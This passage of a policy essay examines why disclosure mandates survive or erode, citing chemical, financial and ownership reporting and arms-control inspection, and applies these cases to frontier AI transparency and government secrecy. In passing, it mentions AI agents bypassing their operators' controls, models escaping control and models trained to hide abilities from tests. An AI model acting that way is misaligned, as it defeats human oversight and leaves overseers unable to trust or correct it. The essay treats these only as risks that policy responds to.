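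The theory can accommodate this, since it allows for politicians who take up a neglected cause. But some politician nearly always might, so the theory explains outcomes afterwards better than it predicts them. The researchers also chose and graded their own cases. Their later book, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), examined eighteen policies from the United States and elsewhere and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. Eighteen is still a small sample, since, according to a review in The American Prospect, they counted 133 that the US federal government alone had adopted between 1996 and 2005.

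### Chemical releases

The Toxics Release Inventory began as a small part of a 1986 law on chemical emergencies, which Congress passed after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Each year, manufacturers must report how many pounds of each listed chemical every plant releases into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, at first saw it as burdensome paperwork.

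Reporters and community groups used the data to rank plants, and large companies such as Monsanto and 3M promised to cut their releases sharply. According to Fung and colleagues, EPA reports showed that releases fell by roughly half between 1988 and 1999. Actual releases may have fallen less, because companies estimated their own figures and could change their methods without notice. The list of covered chemicals more than doubled, mainly because the Clinton administration made expanding it a priority.

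In 2002, Fung and colleagues thought environmental groups might continue to prevent the inventory from eroding. The Bush administration tested this in December 2006, when the EPA let more plants use a short form that names a chemical but gives no quantity. For most chemicals, the EPA raised the limit for using the form from 500 pounds in a plant's waste each year to 5,000 pounds, of which the plant could release up to 2,000.

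The looser rule saved manufacturers some paperwork, and plants that qualified could still file the full report. But if a plant chose the short form, its neighbours could not tell whether it had released 2,000 pounds or nothing. Environmental groups objected and a dozen states sued. In March 2009, after two years of reports under the looser rule, a new Congress restored the old limits through a spending law.

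The inventory grew again in 2019, when Congress added more than 170 of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS and provided for others to be added automatically. This case supports the theory fairly well, although the environmental groups needed a change of government to win.

### Quarterly reports in Britain and the United States

Britain is the closest test of whether companies keep disclosing after the law stops requiring it. From 2007, a European directive required listed companies to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports. A government-commissioned review in 2012 argued that frequent reporting encouraged managers and investors to focus too much on the short term, and Britain ended the requirement in November 2014.

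Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2017 that fewer than 10% of British companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, after it became voluntary. Those that stopped lost some analyst coverage. The researchers found no evidence that the requirement had made companies invest less, which undermines the main reason for ending it.

The companies paid for these reports, and investors and analysts used them. If a company had stopped while its competitors continued, investors would have wondered what had gone wrong, as they usually do when a company ends a regular disclosure. Continuing also cost little, because the British statement could be a short description without full accounts.

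Some users of the reports then changed their minds. In 2016 the Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, asked companies to drop quarterly reports and focus on the long term, and more companies did so. The 2015 result therefore shows that a disclosure can outlast its mandate for a year or so if its readers still want it, but not that companies would have continued if their readers had lost interest.

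The United States has required quarterly reports since 1970, but on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to make them optional. Under the proposal, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a company could file a new Form 10-S every six months instead of the quarterly Form 10-Q. According to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* by Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026), the new form would require the same types of disclosure as the 10-Q. Investors would receive some of that information later than they do now.

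The British figure probably overstates how many US companies would keep filing the full quarterly Form 10-Q. That form takes much more work than a British interim statement, so a company would save more by dropping it. Many companies might instead publish a shorter quarterly statement with figures they choose themselves.

### Payments to governments by oil and mining companies

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make listed oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. Anti-corruption groups wanted citizens of resource-rich countries to see how much their governments received and ask where the money had gone. The companies bore the costs, and the American Petroleum Institute argued that the figures would help foreign competitors that did not have to disclose anything.

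The SEC needed three attempts to produce a rule that lasted. It issued the first in 2012, but a federal judge struck it down the next year in a case brought by the American Petroleum Institute. It issued the second in June 2016, late enough for the next Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel it in February 2017, and President Trump signed the resolution before any company had to report.

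The Congressional Review Act also bars an agency from issuing a new rule that is "substantially the same" as a cancelled one. But the 2010 law still required a rule, so the SEC issued a weaker one in December 2020. It lets companies combine many operations into one "project". For example, all of a company's oil wells in one province may count as a single project, so a village cannot learn what the company paid for the wells nearby. Companies filed their first reports under this rule in 2024.

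Some companies had continued to disclose payments without a US rule because other governments required it. Shell and BP have published payments for individual projects since 2016 under British law, and Canada and the European Union have similar laws. The US duty also survived because it was required by law, since Congress had cancelled the SEC's rule but not its own instruction to write one.

If Congress assigned a federal agency to write AI disclosure rules, frontier developers could benefit from the same kind of cancellation. The agency would probably write a weaker replacement, since the developers would already have defeated the stronger version.

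### The register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to tell the US Treasury who owned or controlled them, so investigators could trace money through shell companies. Congress passed it with support from both parties. The duty began in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

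Small-business groups fought the law from the start. In December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked it nationwide. An appeals court revived it on 23 December and suspended it again on 26 December, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. The last nationwide order blocking the law ended in February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against US companies or citizens, and later that month it exempted them by rule.

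The exemption took effect before the public could comment. In *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), FinCEN, the U.S. Treasury bureau in charge, estimated that about 20,000 existing foreign companies still had to report, plus about 5,000 new ones each year. It described the 20,000 as 0.6% of the original number, but the share is closer to 0.06%. The bureau made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026, according to the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

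The Treasury did this without a repeal, by using an exemption power in the law. The Treasury Secretary could exempt any "class of entities" whose reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators, if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed. The Secretary used this power to exempt every US company. FinCEN acknowledged that the change could increase the risk of illicit finance, but noted that banks still have to ask many companies who owns them when they open an account.

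A day before the Treasury suspended enforcement, Elon Musk told a comedian on X that he could look into the rule, and Democrats in Congress have asked whether Musk was responsible for the suspension. The timing is weak evidence that he was, because the businesses affected had opposed the law for years and a new administration was already cutting regulation.

The cost of this duty was spread across many companies, whereas the theory assumes it is concentrated on a few. FinCEN expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year, which is less than $300 for each company originally covered. Yet the companies were well organized. According to NFIB's *More than 100 associations join a coalition to support destroying sensitive data* (2026), a statement from a small-business lobby, over 100 trade associations urged the Treasury to make the exemption permanent. The register's main users were government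 investigators, who cannot easily campaign against a government. The public could not search the register, so few voters noticed its loss.

US companies also had no reason to keep reporting their owners voluntarily, because filing that information in a closed government database would gain them nothing with customers or lenders. British companies, by contrast, could reassure their investors by publishing quarterly figures.

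Companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption, and the Treasury plans to delete those of US companies and citizens. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* gives the deadline as February 2027. Past disclosures are therefore safe only if someone outside the government has a copy. The incident reports and summaries of internal use that AI developers give California are also confidential, so a later state government might be able to delete them if record-keeping laws allowed it.

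Two county prosecutors have sued to restore the duty and save the records, as did 20 states and the District of Columbia on 27 October 2026. The states argue that Congress did not allow the Treasury to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it was unclear whether the deletion had already begun. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, who co-sponsored an earlier version of the law, and a Democratic colleague also said that the final rule undermines the law's clear intent.

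The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains a narrower example, the power to raise thresholds. Congress can limit such a power by capping how large a change an official may make, or by requiring a vote before any change that would exempt most covered companies.

### Greenhouse gases

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program resembles the Toxics Release Inventory. Large industrial sites have reported their emissions in tonnes to the EPA every year since 2010, and environmental groups have a strong interest in the figures. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* that about 8,200 large emitters have to file, and that the EPA had used the data to compile the world's most complete inventory of these emissions.

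Strong user groups and a common unit of measurement were not enough to make the EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme safe. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end the reporting duty for 46 of the 47 types of source the programme covers. The National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* names the petroleum sector as the exception.

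EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The manufacturers' association had asked for this the previous autumn. The EPA said it would deal with the rest of the proposal in later decisions, and Chemnick reported that the agency expected to finish by October. If it did, most emitters might never have to report their 2025 emissions. The delay could therefore end their reporting duty a year early without a separate decision to cancel that year's reports.

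The difference from the chemical inventory seems mainly legal. Congress wrote the duty to report chemical releases into a statute, while the EPA created most of the greenhouse-gas programme by rule, under its general Clean Air Act powers. Congress later relied on the programme's petroleum data in a methane law, which helps explain why the EPA treated that sector separately. Manufacturers could still publish their emissions voluntarily, but the public would lose the common methods and the near-complete list of large sites that make the figures comparable.

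The register of company owners did not last, even though it was set up by statute, because the statute included a broad power to grant exemptions. In this respect, SB 53 is better protected than New York's law, which lets a state office make rules.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mary Graham, one of the three theorists, applied their work to AI soon after the White House commitments of July 2023. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, she warned that transparency is "not a quick fix" and may take years or decades to make products safer. Her model was corporate financial reporting. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 left out railroads and banks and did not at first standardize the reports, but accountants, auditors and rating agencies gradually gained an interest in keeping the system going.

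Graham thought AI would be harder to cover with disclosure rules, because the technology is advancing quickly, its uses are diverse and its risks are uncertain. She wanted regulators to monitor whether disclosure was working, update the rules often and enforce them against evasion. She also saw a possible consensus that companies should disclose how they train their models, which safety protocols they follow and what risks they have found.

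Updating the rules often, as she advises, conflicts with the need for comparable figures. A pound of a chemical meant the same in 1999 as in 1988, so neighbours could see whether a plant had improved. AI tests do not last nearly as long. Even the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed nearly all its indicators for the 2025 edition. If a developer replaces a test every year, readers may be unable to tell whether its models have become safer or the new test is easier.

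AI risk also has no standard unit of measurement. Companies report their finances in dollars and food labels list fat in grams, but there is no accepted unit for how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Legislators decide which developers to regulate by counting the computing operations used to train a model. These are easy to count, but they are a weak guide to how dangerous the model is.

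The chemical inventory suggests that a crude measure can still be useful. Its totals count a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a deadly one, yet publishing them embarrassed companies into promising cuts. AI developers might similarly report how many times they lost control of a model each quarter. That count would also ignore severity, and a company that looked harder would report more cases. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as losing control, and accountants' experience suggests this could take a long time.

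Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an authority could read every safety framework and notice a missing report within days, whereas the Labor Department struggled to keep up with thousands of unions. But so few companies can easily coordinate their lobbying, and each has enough at stake to lobby alone.

Business customers are the readers of AI disclosures most similar to institutional investors, because they buy repeatedly and can ask for information in a contract. But they mostly need to know whether a model will work and keep their data safe. They have less reason to demand evidence about a catastrophe that would mainly harm other people.

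Safety researchers and advocacy groups want that evidence, but they lack the leverage that merger reviews gave community groups over banks. A US developer can release a model without a regulator's approval, so there is no pending decision that these groups could try to influence with a bad test result. The EU comes closer to offering that leverage because its AI Office can order a model off the market. But outside groups may see only summaries of what developers send the office, while the community groups had access to the same lending figures as the regulators.

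## What secrecy is worth to national governments

Governments and advocacy groups both want to read the safety evidence that frontier developers hold, but a government may want to be the only outside reader and so object to publication. If a test shows that a model can break into the computers of electricity companies, officials can use the result to repair those computers, but a hostile country could use it to attack them.

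Since September 2021, China's rules have required companies there to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their products within two days. The same rules forbid anyone from giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. That November, Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relied on. It told the foundation that maintains Log4j before it told the ministry, and the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

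The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar conflict, because it spies on foreign computers and also protects secret American ones. It can use an unknown software flaw for spying or help the manufacturer repair it. A repaired flaw is of little use to spies, but keeping a flaw secret leaves the American public exposed to it. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. Two years later, hackers used a stolen NSA tool in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

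### How much inspection an agreement can bear

The same conflict arises between governments. Countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries refuse because inspectors would also see things that would help the other side win a war.

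In their model, one country promises not to arm and the other monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period. Secret arming succeeds with probability λ, is worth G if it succeeds and costs k. The monitoring country can offer a reward worth S for compliance, and withdraws it if it catches the cheat or the new weapon appears. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first country keeps its promise if

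[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 10, S is 3 and k is 0.5. Monitoring then has to detect cheating at least 37.5% of the time. If a technical advance raises λ to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to about 76%, because faster cheating leaves less time to detect it.

There is also a maximum tolerable level of inspection, because the more the inspectors learn, the more their government could gain by attacking. Beyond that level, it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If the maximum is 50%, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. More generally, an agreement can exist only if the minimum useful level is no higher than the maximum tolerable one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

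Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him. Saddam also told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak he was, so the United States may not have been the only country he feared. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies, which would have required inspectors. In the Cold War, negotiations over medium-range missiles succeeded once both sides came to see inspections as less dangerous.

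### Inspecting computing power and inspecting models

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can detect a violation with a modest number of visits. Bomb-making takes little space, can pass for ordinary explosives testing and might happen at any military base, so inspectors would need to see a great deal that has nothing to do with the ban. Computing power and AI models differ in a similar way.

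A limit on total computing use would be the easier limit to check. Data centres for frontier training are enormous, and Belfield noted that satellite images often show their gas turbines or power lines. He also argued that a one-gigawatt site makes economic sense only for training, but that has probably become less true as developers need more computing power to serve customers. Satellite images cannot show whether a site is training models or serving customers. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without learning how a model works, but to find out what the chips were used for, they would need records that might also identify military customers.

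A ban on a particular ability, such as attacking power grids without human help, would require inspectors to test models or examine their internals. A trained model is a file that fits on a few disks, so a violator could hide it almost anywhere. An inspector with full access could copy a model that the developer spent billions to make. Even supervised tests could reveal how to trick a model that an army relies on. Useful inspections would therefore require much more access than rival governments would tolerate, so an agreement between them looks unlikely.

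When inspectors cannot easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need more access. If the technology is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy, that access exposes more secrets (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). AI has both features. Better tools do not necessarily help, because small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*).

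Technical designs might let governments tolerate more disclosure. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. The developer would later provide records of how it produced the snapshots, and inspectors would check the records on a computer that both sides trusted, without seeing the model. But both sides would also have to trust the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in chips it sold to China, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept a monitoring device designed in the United States.

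### International bodies that keep secrets

A government that discovers cheating has to decide whether to reveal its evidence, a problem Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). If the government publishes a spy's report or a satellite image, the cheat may learn how to hide better. Publication can also make other countries less willing to comply, because they learn that somebody else is breaking the rules.

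Carnegie and Carson found that governments share more evidence with international organizations that can protect it. In February 1993, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite images of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea at a closed meeting. The secret evidence made the accusation possible, and the board demanded an inspection. North Korea did not comply, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

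The same approach can work for commercial secrets, which companies are reluctant to reveal in trade and investment disputes. An international AI body might likewise receive intelligence about a hidden training run and a developer's confidential test results. But the public cannot check such evidence, and governments with the best spies gain influence over the body's decisions.

### How governments leave transparency arrangements

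World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe* describes the military transparency arrangements that countries built up after the Cold War as in sharp decline. Within six years, governments ended or interrupted three of the best-known arrangements, two of them without using a withdrawal clause.

| Arrangement | Notice period | How it ended | What observers lost |
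|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies Treaty | Six months | The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left in November. Russia left in December 2021 | Observation flights over both countries, with photographs open to all members |
| New START | Three months for withdrawal, none for suspension | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 | Up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges and notices of missile movements |
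| Additional Protocol in Iran | None in practice, because Iran had never ratified it | Iran gave about a week's notice and stopped applying it on 23 February 2021 | Short-notice visits to undeclared sites and information on centrifuge production |

The United States lost little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty because it has its own spy satellites, but smaller members lost some of their few independent images of Russia. Photographs taken earlier remained available. A US law required the administration to inform Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, but the administration did not wait.

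The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes Russia's 2023 decision as a suspension of New START's transparency process. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. American satellites could still count Russian missile silos, but they could not count the warheads inside each missile, as the inspections had been largely meant to do. Sada El-Balad's *Trilateral Agreement Between America, Russia and China* (2026), an Egyptian report in Arabic, covers a dialogue on nuclear risks between the three countries, announced on 19 November 2026. The joint statement had no timetable for binding talks.

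Russia did promise to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A launch notice reveals little that satellites would not detect within minutes, and it helps prevent an accidental war. Governments seem to continue disclosures like this the longest, because these make them safer while revealing almost no secrets.

Iran's case shows the damage a temporary gap in monitoring can do. Some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept recording after February 2021, but Iran removed 27 of them in June 2022. The agency later said it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended all cooperation with the agency, and some Iranian officials accused it of having helped the attackers. If an AI developer stopped logging what its internal models did, an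 inspector who arrived a year later would have the same difficulty reconstructing what had happened.

Treaty notice periods at least give the other side some warning, whereas California's SB 53 lets a developer explain a changed safety framework afterwards.

### The 2026 order on testing frontier models

The US federal government now collects information about frontier models through a scheme the public knows little about. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

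The order forbids agencies to treat this as a licensing system. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have been mandatory and a later one would have given agencies 90 days. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers still cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the agency has to run its classified test anyway. This is true of any model on sale to the public, but the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased one.

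The order requires agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require any report to Congress or the public. The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

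Outsiders do not know who takes part either. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies. The Commerce Department had announced in May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for security testing. The details later disappeared from the department's website, according to *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Reuters, 2026). The deals may have continued, but the government withdrew public information about them, and no developer had to break a promise for that to happen.

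Some of the test is kept secret for good reason. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to hide its abilities, and foreign governments could see which attacks the NSA fears most. That does not explain why the threshold or the list of participants must also be secret. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that nobody outside government will be able to comment on the criteria. The law firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency.

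Companies may also worry about offending a government that has so much discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government's role in choosing early users could lead to "weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* notes that the NSA kept working with Anthropic, so agencies do not always act together. But developers also want federal contracts. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that they were pitching ideas to keep those contracts coming while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. Companies in that position have a reason not to publish information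 that officials would prefer to keep private.

Federal agencies do publish some AI safety material. In October, the NSA and two civilian agencies issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 3 December, the White House gave dates for companies to hire outside auditors under its accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The White House also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment is reassuring if correct, but readers cannot check it without the evidence. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026),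 which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to relying entirely on "institutional faith" in such matters.

### What a government can classify

The US government cannot normally classify a company's own research. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If Anthropic and the NSA each ran the same test on a model, the NSA could classify its result while Anthropic remained free to publish its own.

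The Atomic Energy Act restricts information on nuclear weapons design, whoever wrote it, and in principle this could include an AI model's answer. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for such knowledge since 2024, and the public has learned little of what it found. Another law lets the government keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Contracts are probably the most common way the government secures secrecy, because a developer that works with classified material agrees to protect it. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

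SB 53 lets developers redact information on national security grounds, but these redactions are unusually hard to check. A developer that does not know what the NSA has classified may redact too much out of caution, or cite national security to hide a commercial secret. The developer has to keep the unredacted text, but if that text contained classified information, state officials without security clearances could not read it. A classified NSA test might not even leave a visible redaction, because a developer whose own framework does not mention the test can probably leave it out of its model report.

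The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could therefore have to give the EU a full account of the model it sells to the public without having to disclose anything about a system it builds only for an army.

### The United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

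Neither quoted statement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. He also asked who will be at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described a case in which a channel could help. If AI agents got out of control and entered sensitive Chinese or American systems, the country they came from would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack.

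Such a channel requires little disclosure by the standard of Coe and Vaynman's model. A government can warn of an incident by disclosing only that something has gone wrong and where, although even this reveals that a developer lost control of a powerful model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had larger aims, including the exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing a test also shows the other side which dangers the test can detect, and therefore which ones it might miss.

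Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

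A government can also withdraw from a hotline by not answering it, and may do so just when relations are worst and the hotline would be most useful. China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

China's disclosure rules give the state far more information than they give the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of publicly available chatbots that could influence public opinion, and register them with the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments. Yet DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their model weights and detailed technical papers, while their American rivals mostly keep such information secret. Chinese officials have apparently judged that China gains more from the wide use of its models than it loses by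 showing how they work. That could change if one of these models proved valuable to the military.

### When companies and governments value secrecy differently

How likely a disclosure is depends on what the company and the government each expect to lose from it. A company mainly fears competitors, lawsuits and regulators, while a government fears hostile countries and criminals, so they often want to hide different things.

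| Company's secrecy value | Government's secrecy value | Example | Disclosure most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A safety framework | Public disclosure, even without a law |
| High | Low | The sources of training data | Public disclosure, if a law requires it |
| Low | High | Proof that a model can attack a type of network | A general statement to the public and details to the government |
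| High | High | Training methods and data centre security | Confidential disclosure to the home government, at most |

When secrecy is worth little to either the company or the government, the company loses little by publishing and officials have no reason to interfere. Disclosure of these documents is fairly durable, but they may also be the least informative.

Most disputes so far have been about information that only the company wants to hide. For example, Belfield's list of what developers could disclose before training includes the planned dates. Companies may call these dates commercially sensitive because rivals could change their own release plans in response, but schools and job centres could use them to prepare. A legislature can require disclosure of such information without worrying about national security, so the duty survives as long as it withstands lawsuits and lobbying.

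When only the government values secrecy, the developer may be eager to publish. Anthropic gained attention by announcing that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, but publishing details of the unrepaired ones would have helped attackers. Officials usually cannot forbid such an announcement, so they must persuade the company or rely on its contracts. The company is then likely to publish its claim but show the evidence only to the government.

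Public disclosure is weakest when secrecy is valuable to both the company and the government, because each has a reason to end disclosure. California's proposed reports on how developers divide their computing power could run into this problem. Rival governments and competitors could use the share that goes to automated AI research to judge how fast American models are improving. Federal officials might object to a state collecting the figure at all.

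### Will development become more secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* (2025), expects both companies and governments to benefit from keeping more of the important information secret. He argues that once a model can speed up AI research, its developer may gain more by using it internally than by selling it, and that a release would show rivals what it can do. He also expects officials to help the company hide the model from China once they see it as a military asset. The public would then see only older models, while a small group made decisions about the newest ones.

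In an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo called training AGI in secret dangerous because too few experts could check the company's safety arguments, and because insiders could use the model to gain power over everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, made a similar forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) but wanted the US government to run a closely guarded project, because he thought China would otherwise steal the models.

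Events in 2026 support part of the forecast. Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos, and it does not plan to sell the stronger model it revealed in August. The White House has also kept its testing framework secret. But Anthropic announced both models itself. So far, developers have restricted access to their strongest models more than they have hidden that those models exist.

One reason to doubt that full secrecy will follow is that developers need enormous sums from customers and investors, and anyone who uses a model can learn a good deal about its abilities. This argument would weaken if a company could earn enough from its hidden models' inventions.

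Commercial demand has overcome military secrecy before, in the case of encryption. In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted the order within months, after protests. Companies later needed strong encryption to do business online, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its export limits. But encryption mainly protects its users and becomes more reliable when outsiders examine it, so the precedent applies better to AI testing methods and safeguards than to a model that can attack other countries' computers.

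Stopping publication can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If developers suddenly stopped discussing a new AI ability, a rival government could notice in the same way, while most of the public would not.

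Kokotajlo does not think secrecy is inevitable. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, including in a model they have not released. Such a notice would reveal that the capability exists but not how to reproduce it. It would still put a government at some disadvantage, because a rival that knows a capability is possible will try harder to build it.

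## Institutions that receive and check disclosures

A disclosure duty can stay in force after the office that receives the reports stops reading them. The risk is greatest for confidential reports, because outside journalists and researchers can't point out what the office has missed. Public agencies, private auditors and researchers working inside the companies check some of what frontier developers disclose. Most of them rely on a government or company that could cut off their money or access.

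### Five public recipients

| Body | Legal basis | Size | Powers over developers | Who can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | State law, with SB 53 for its AI work | SB 53 sets no staff or budget | Receives reports, but the attorney general has to sue | The governor or the legislature |
| New York's office within the Department of Financial Services | The RAISE Act | The act sets no staff number | Makes rules and receives filings | The governor, through the head of the department, or the legislature |
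| EU AI Office | A Commission decision of January 2024, with powers from the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Demands documents and tests models, and the Commission can impose fines | The Commission, although changing the powers requires a new law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department's general powers | About $10 million from Congress for 2024 | None, since companies agree to tests | The commerce secretary |
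| UK AI Security Institute | A government decision, with no statute | About £66 million a year | None, since companies agree to tests | The science secretary |

California's emergency office mainly coordinates responses to wildfires, floods and earthquakes. It cannot fine a developer itself (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Soon after SB 53 took effect, the office had posted contact details on its website but had not released an official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In September, Newsom made the office one of two agencies responsible for recommending changes to the law, Kuang reported.

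SB 53 also lets the office accept incident reports made under a federal rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Developers could then report to a federal agency instead, and California might not notice if that agency stopped acting on the reports.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and already makes them report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Its AI office can therefore draw on the experience of colleagues who handle similar reports. The department charges the firms it supervises for the cost of supervision, and the RAISE Act appears to extend this to large frontier developers. That would protect the office from state budget cuts, though a department head with other priorities could still neglect it.

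The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers, but many of its staff promote AI research and adoption rather than supervise models. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it would find it hard to deny later that it had been warned.

### Two institutes under new names

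Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 without passing a law. In February 2025 Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech.

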